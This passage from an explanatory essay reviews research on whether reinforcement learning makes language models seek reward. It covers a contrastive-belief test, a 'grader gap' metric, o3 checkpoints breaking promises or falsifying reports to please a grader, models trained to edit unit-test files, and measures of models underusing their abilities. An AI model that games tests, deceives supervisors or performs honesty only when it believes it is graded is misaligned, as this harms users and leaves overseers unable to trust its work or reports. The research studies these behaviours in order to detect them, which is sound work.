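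New feedback can distinguish between these possibilities only if the policy dataset includes situations in which they lead to different answers. The levels with misplaced coins provided such situations. But engineers have to think of the right situations to add, and many things may accompany reward.

Errors in a learned reward complicate Turner's argument because they separate reward from the intended outcome during training itself. Suppose the reward model gives the highest score to the answer the designers want on 90 prompts out of 100, and to a fabricated study on the other 10. Training would then strengthen a tendency to give the highest-scoring answer on all 100 prompts, while it would strengthen a tendency to inform the user on 90 and weaken it on 10, a net of 80. If the two tendencies are equally easy to learn and every update is the same size, training favours the first by 100 to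 80.

Some goals may be harder to learn than others. To pursue high reward-model scores across situations, a policy needs some way to predict them, and the CoinRun agent's only input is the screen. A language model may have already learned a good deal about graders from its training text, so it is more likely to pursue reward than any of the game-playing agents were.

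## Whether training makes language models pursue goals or reward

A language model that writes good code to help its user behaves the same as one that writes it to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards good code. The grader is whatever scores the output, whether a learned reward model, a program that runs tests or a monitor after release. To tell the two models apart, researchers need cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, much as the CoinRun tests placed the coin away from the end of the level to separate those two goals.

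### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeking model could pass the obvious test, which is to state in the prompt that the grader and the user disagree and see whose side the model takes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, found that models can recognise what this is testing. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice.

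They instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all written as if a made-up fact were true. ("Belief" here means information that the model can recall and that affects its behaviour.) The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might simply copy the example.

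Changing a single belief isn't enough to show whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval. Suppose the documents claim that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began writing them.

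Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against a rival authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader wants them, users don't})-\text{rate}(\text{users want them, grader doesn't})$$

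If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that serves its users would show the opposite pattern, with a gap of −60. A model that writes comprehensions 70% of the time out of habit would do so in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that both authorities influence equally would also have a gap of zero, because the gap measures only the grader's influence relative to the other authority's.

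Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, the main results use log-odds, which for a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a change from 50% to 80% is as large as a change from 80% to about 94%.

### How the gap changed during training

The main experiment compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. It is unclear from this description whether the rewards came from a learned model, coded graders or both.

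The team compared the grader with three other authorities: the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because there is little reason to expect a model to favour it. The documents concerned three matters of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. To cover every pair of authorities in both directions, the team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

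Averaged over all tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, with an estimated probability of 1.000 in each case. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

The trend was clear on short Python problems, but the gap between grader and users probably shrank on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The models may have sought reward less in those settings, or they may have failed to recall what they had learned from the documents.

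The gradient formula for a single prompt suggests when training should make reward-seeking more common. Suppose a share *p* of the policy's answers come from reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of *r*ₛ, while the rest earn *r*ₒ. If *z* is the logit that controls the share, then

$$J=p\,r_s+(1-p)\,r_o,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z}=p(1-p)(r_s-r_o)$$

Training makes reasoning about the grader more common only where answers that use it score higher than the model's other answers. If 1% of answers initially use it and they score 0.3 higher than the rest, the gradient is only about 0.003. But training can reinforce a general tendency to consider the grader on every task where it helps, as it did with the general tendency to approach the target in the maze example.

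The same formula shows why ordinary training may not remove reward-seeking. If a reward-seeker and an honest helper earn equal scores, the bracket is zero, so training doesn't shift the policy towards the helper. Adding more tasks that the grader scores correctly doesn't change this.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. In one coding task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish, but to get the necessary permissions it must first promise its supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

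| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap there was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

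In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments. It then reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it stopped honestly, and went ahead with what it called "explicit deception".

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that graders reward completion therefore left its behaviour almost unchanged, while believing that they reward honesty made it behave well. It is encouraging that the model could keep its promises, but its honesty depended on a belief about grading and might disappear if the model came to believe that nobody was checking.

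This test is narrower than the one on coding style. It used two checkpoints instead of four, and the documents described dilemmas much like the ones in the tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what the grader rewarded. Comparing the copies should cancel most of that effect, since both were given text about honesty.

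### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward-seeking is a general tendency, while reward hacking is one way of getting a high score. Neither implies the other, as Højmark and colleagues explain in their summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). For example, a model that reward hacks may have learned to skip difficult tests automatically, without reasoning about how its work is scored. Likewise, a reward-seeker may behave impeccably because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

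Still, models that cheat in many different ways are more likely to be reward-seekers, so they are a useful check on the method. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained with a coded grader, which ran unit tests and rewarded any passing solution. Both models had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, using the same documents as before. The table shows the gap for list comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three rivals.

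| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned unit tests that could be edited, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models adopted the grader's preferred coding style. Redwood also noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up cheating faster and reasoned about reward more openly than Kimi, which fits the larger change. The gap also grew in most of the other tasks, although Kimi's results on the promise task were too noisy to interpret.

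The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b shows that a model can favour the grader without deliberate training in reward hacking. Absolute gaps are hard to interpret, though, because documents about one authority may be more believable than documents about another. Changes between versions of one model are more informative, since the documents are the same for every version.

To check that the method doesn't always point to the grader, the team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model still slightly favoured the grader. Training had shifted it towards the user, but it had started out favouring the grader.

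### Could something else explain the rise?

The gap might have grown only because later checkpoints are better at using what they read. When questioned directly, all four o3 checkpoints recalled the documents accurately, but the late checkpoint brought them up more often while working on tasks. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap still grew against all three rivals, with an estimated probability of at least 0.997. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten task sets, and none on several, so the check rests on little data.

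The rise also appeared among answers of similar length and in the raw rates, so neither longer reasoning nor the log-odds scale accounted for it. Another possible explanation is that a model that is better at programming may associate coding style more closely with graders than with company executives. The team suggests testing the grader against Python's official style guide, an authority also closely associated with code, but hasn't yet done so.

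The largest limitation is that the trend comes from one training run of one model, measured mostly on short programming tasks. The fine-tuning could also have had unintended effects on the models, and the team did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned versions on unrelated prompts. Random variation between fine-tuning runs seems a smaller concern. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by only 4 percentage points, though the runs shared most of their documents.

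### Does reward hacking refute Turner?

Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not pursue reward. Reasoning models have since become notorious for cheating on coding tests, but this doesn't refute his claim. A model can find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into its program, without pursuing a high score. It might only be trying to complete the task as it understands it.

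Pursuing a goal and pursuing reward are hard to distinguish in practice. Suppose a model is asked to make a program run faster and instead overwrites the timer so that it always reads zero. The timer is part of both the user's description of the task and the grader's calculation of the score, so we can't tell from the model's action which of these it was trying to satisfy.

A better reply to Turner is that a language model, unlike his tidying robot, was trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Some of its first attempts at a task may therefore already include reasoning about the grader. If those attempts score well, an update can make such reasoning more common.

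Models sometimes reason about how their answers will be graded. In one test, a late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but stray text beside the request described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints each mentioned the grader in their reasoning in about 30% of transcripts.

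Written reasoning is weak evidence about motives, however. A model that writes "to get a higher reward" might be loosely saying "to do well", imitating stories about AI, or seeking reward as a means to some other aim. A model can also track the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor reading the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The full study reports stronger evidence from Anthropic that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

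The grader gap is also causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model's belief and its behaviour changed. It still doesn't show that the model would reliably choose reward over the task, as Turner's reward optimiser would. The gap would be the same whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. A preference for the grader's quotation marks also doesn't show that the model would tamper with its reward if it could. But developers have reason to worry about a model that breaks promises to please a grader, even if it isn't pursuing the grader's score itself.

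### Whether models use their full abilities on a task

If a model pursued its given task wholeheartedly, it would use whatever relevant abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measure:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability}-\text{random performance}}$$

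A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The measures in the previous section, by contrast, can give a low score to an agent that makes full use of limited abilities.

The tasks involved building towers from simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each height measurement was noisy, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. To estimate the model's full ability, the researchers first asked it only to measure blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it measures as tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 17 and the model's average 16, the model scores 0.5.

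Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall.

The models ranked similarly across four tasks, and the ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Its developers may have trained it to be brief, which conflicts with taking ten measurements. It may also have been slow to see how the parts of the task fit together, although this seems to have been rare, judging by the logs.

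These results can't show what reinforcement learning contributed. In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues compared eight finished models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rather than checkpoints of one model. The models differ in size, training data and many other ways besides their rewards, and the study did not separate those trained with learned rewards from those trained with coded graders. It also left out reasoning models, because they repeatedly made up the environment's replies. Running the same tests on successive checkpoints would be more informative, because the measure adjusts for growth in ability. A rising score would mean that training had made the model use its abilities more fully, as well as making it more capable.

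### New abilities or more frequent old ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds much to what language models can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards instead of a learned reward model. It concluded that the trained models' reasoning stayed within the limits of their base models.

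The evidence depends on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose the base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and a harder one in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 80% but reduces the second to 0.01%, because the model now almost always uses a method that suits the easier problem.

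| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 40% | 51% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when it gets 256 attempts. In this sense, training has improved an existing ability but narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard training and attributes the limit to problems that the model never solves, which leave the updates no success to reinforce. It argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. The Sokoban agents, which learned to plan from scratch, also show that policy-gradient training can create a new ability. The limit therefore seems to come from what the model samples during training rather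 than from policy gradients themselves.

Sharpening could make a model seek reward, though it is often presented as a reason for thinking that reinforcement learning can't create goals. If a base model considers its grader in 1% of its answers, training only has to make those answers common, which is what a policy gradient does best. Pass@*k* is also the wrong measure of a motive, because a model that could break a promise once in 256 attempts is very different from one that breaks it 87% of the time.

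### When training spreads good behaviour

The same process can also reinforce good conduct. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations in which a model comes under pressure to be dishonest, overconfident or unfair. They added a small share of these to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, using the same amount of computing but without the added conversations. This is a cleaner design than comparing different companies' models, although the team does not specify in its summary whether a learned reward model or some other grader scored the conversations.

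The model trained on the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception, reward hacking and giving harmful advice. Training only on conversations about health also improved its behaviour in other fields, and training on conversations that excluded health and science still improved its behaviour on health. The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with prompts that asked it to play a harmful character, but it stayed just as responsive to prompts that asked for more helpful health advice.

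The model may have acquired good values, but a reward-seeker could also produce most of these results if it had learned that graders reward honesty across many subjects. It would also resist a harmful character if it expected graders to disapprove. Højmark and colleagues warn that training may update a model's beliefs about what is rewarded without changing what it cares about. The tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues don't distinguish these possibilities, but applying the contrastive test to both of their models would help. If the training had made the model value honesty for its own sake, documents claiming that graders dislike honesty should affect the trained model less than the comparison model.

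The two OpenAI studies don't contradict each other, because the o3 run had no safety training. Opinions differ on which influence is stronger when a model gets both kinds of training. One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* guesses that reward-centred motives currently outweigh the differences in how companies train their models' characters. A controlled experiment could test this guess by varying the proportions of the two kinds of data.

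### Telling apart the task, the reward and habit

A language model in training may be trying to do the task, trying to score well, or repeating what has worked before. Each of these could explain most of its behaviour, but they predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Change | If it pursues the task | If it pursues reward | If it follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
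| Documents reverse what the grader rewards | Same behaviour | Follows the grader's new preference | Same behaviour |
| Documents reverse what the user wants | Follows the user's new preference | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| The usual method stops working | Looks for another way to do the task | Looks for another way to score | Repeats the usual method |
| The model learns that nobody will grade its work | Keeps working | May stop making an effort | Keeps to its routine |
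| The model can raise its score without doing the task | Does the task | Raises the score | Does what resembles past successes |

No single row is enough to identify a reward-seeker. The contrastive tests cover versions of the first two rows and can be used to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model with a fixed habit. But a model that pursues the task might also follow the grader's preferences, as a guide to what counts as good work. The documents should therefore also state that the grader's preference is a known mistake, so that a task-pursuer would ignore it while a reward-seeker would still follow it.

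Researchers would need to repeat these tests at several checkpoints of each training run, and start every run from the same model. One run would use a learned reward model, another a coded grader, and a third random rewards, since random rewards alone can change a model's behaviour. The run with the learned reward model matters most here because the clearest evidence so far, from Redwood's models, involves a coded grader. It is harder to guess what a learned reward model will score highly, because a coded grader often leaves visible clues such as test files. Reward-seeking may therefore earn less reward from a learned reward model, at least until the model being trained has worked out what scores highly.

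The answer may also differ between settings. A model might consider its grader on coding tasks but follow habits in casual conversation. The tests should cover both settings and measure how much each explanation accounts for the model's behaviour.

Refitting the reward model during training gives researchers another way to test whether a policy pursues reward. Suppose the old reward model overrated lists and the new one penalises them. Before training the policy against the new reward model, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the policy on documents that describe the change and another on unrelated documents. A reward-seeking policy that learned of the change would stop writing lists at once. A policy that writes lists out of habit would stop only as further updates made lists less likely, and one whose goal is to inform the reader would keep the useful lists.
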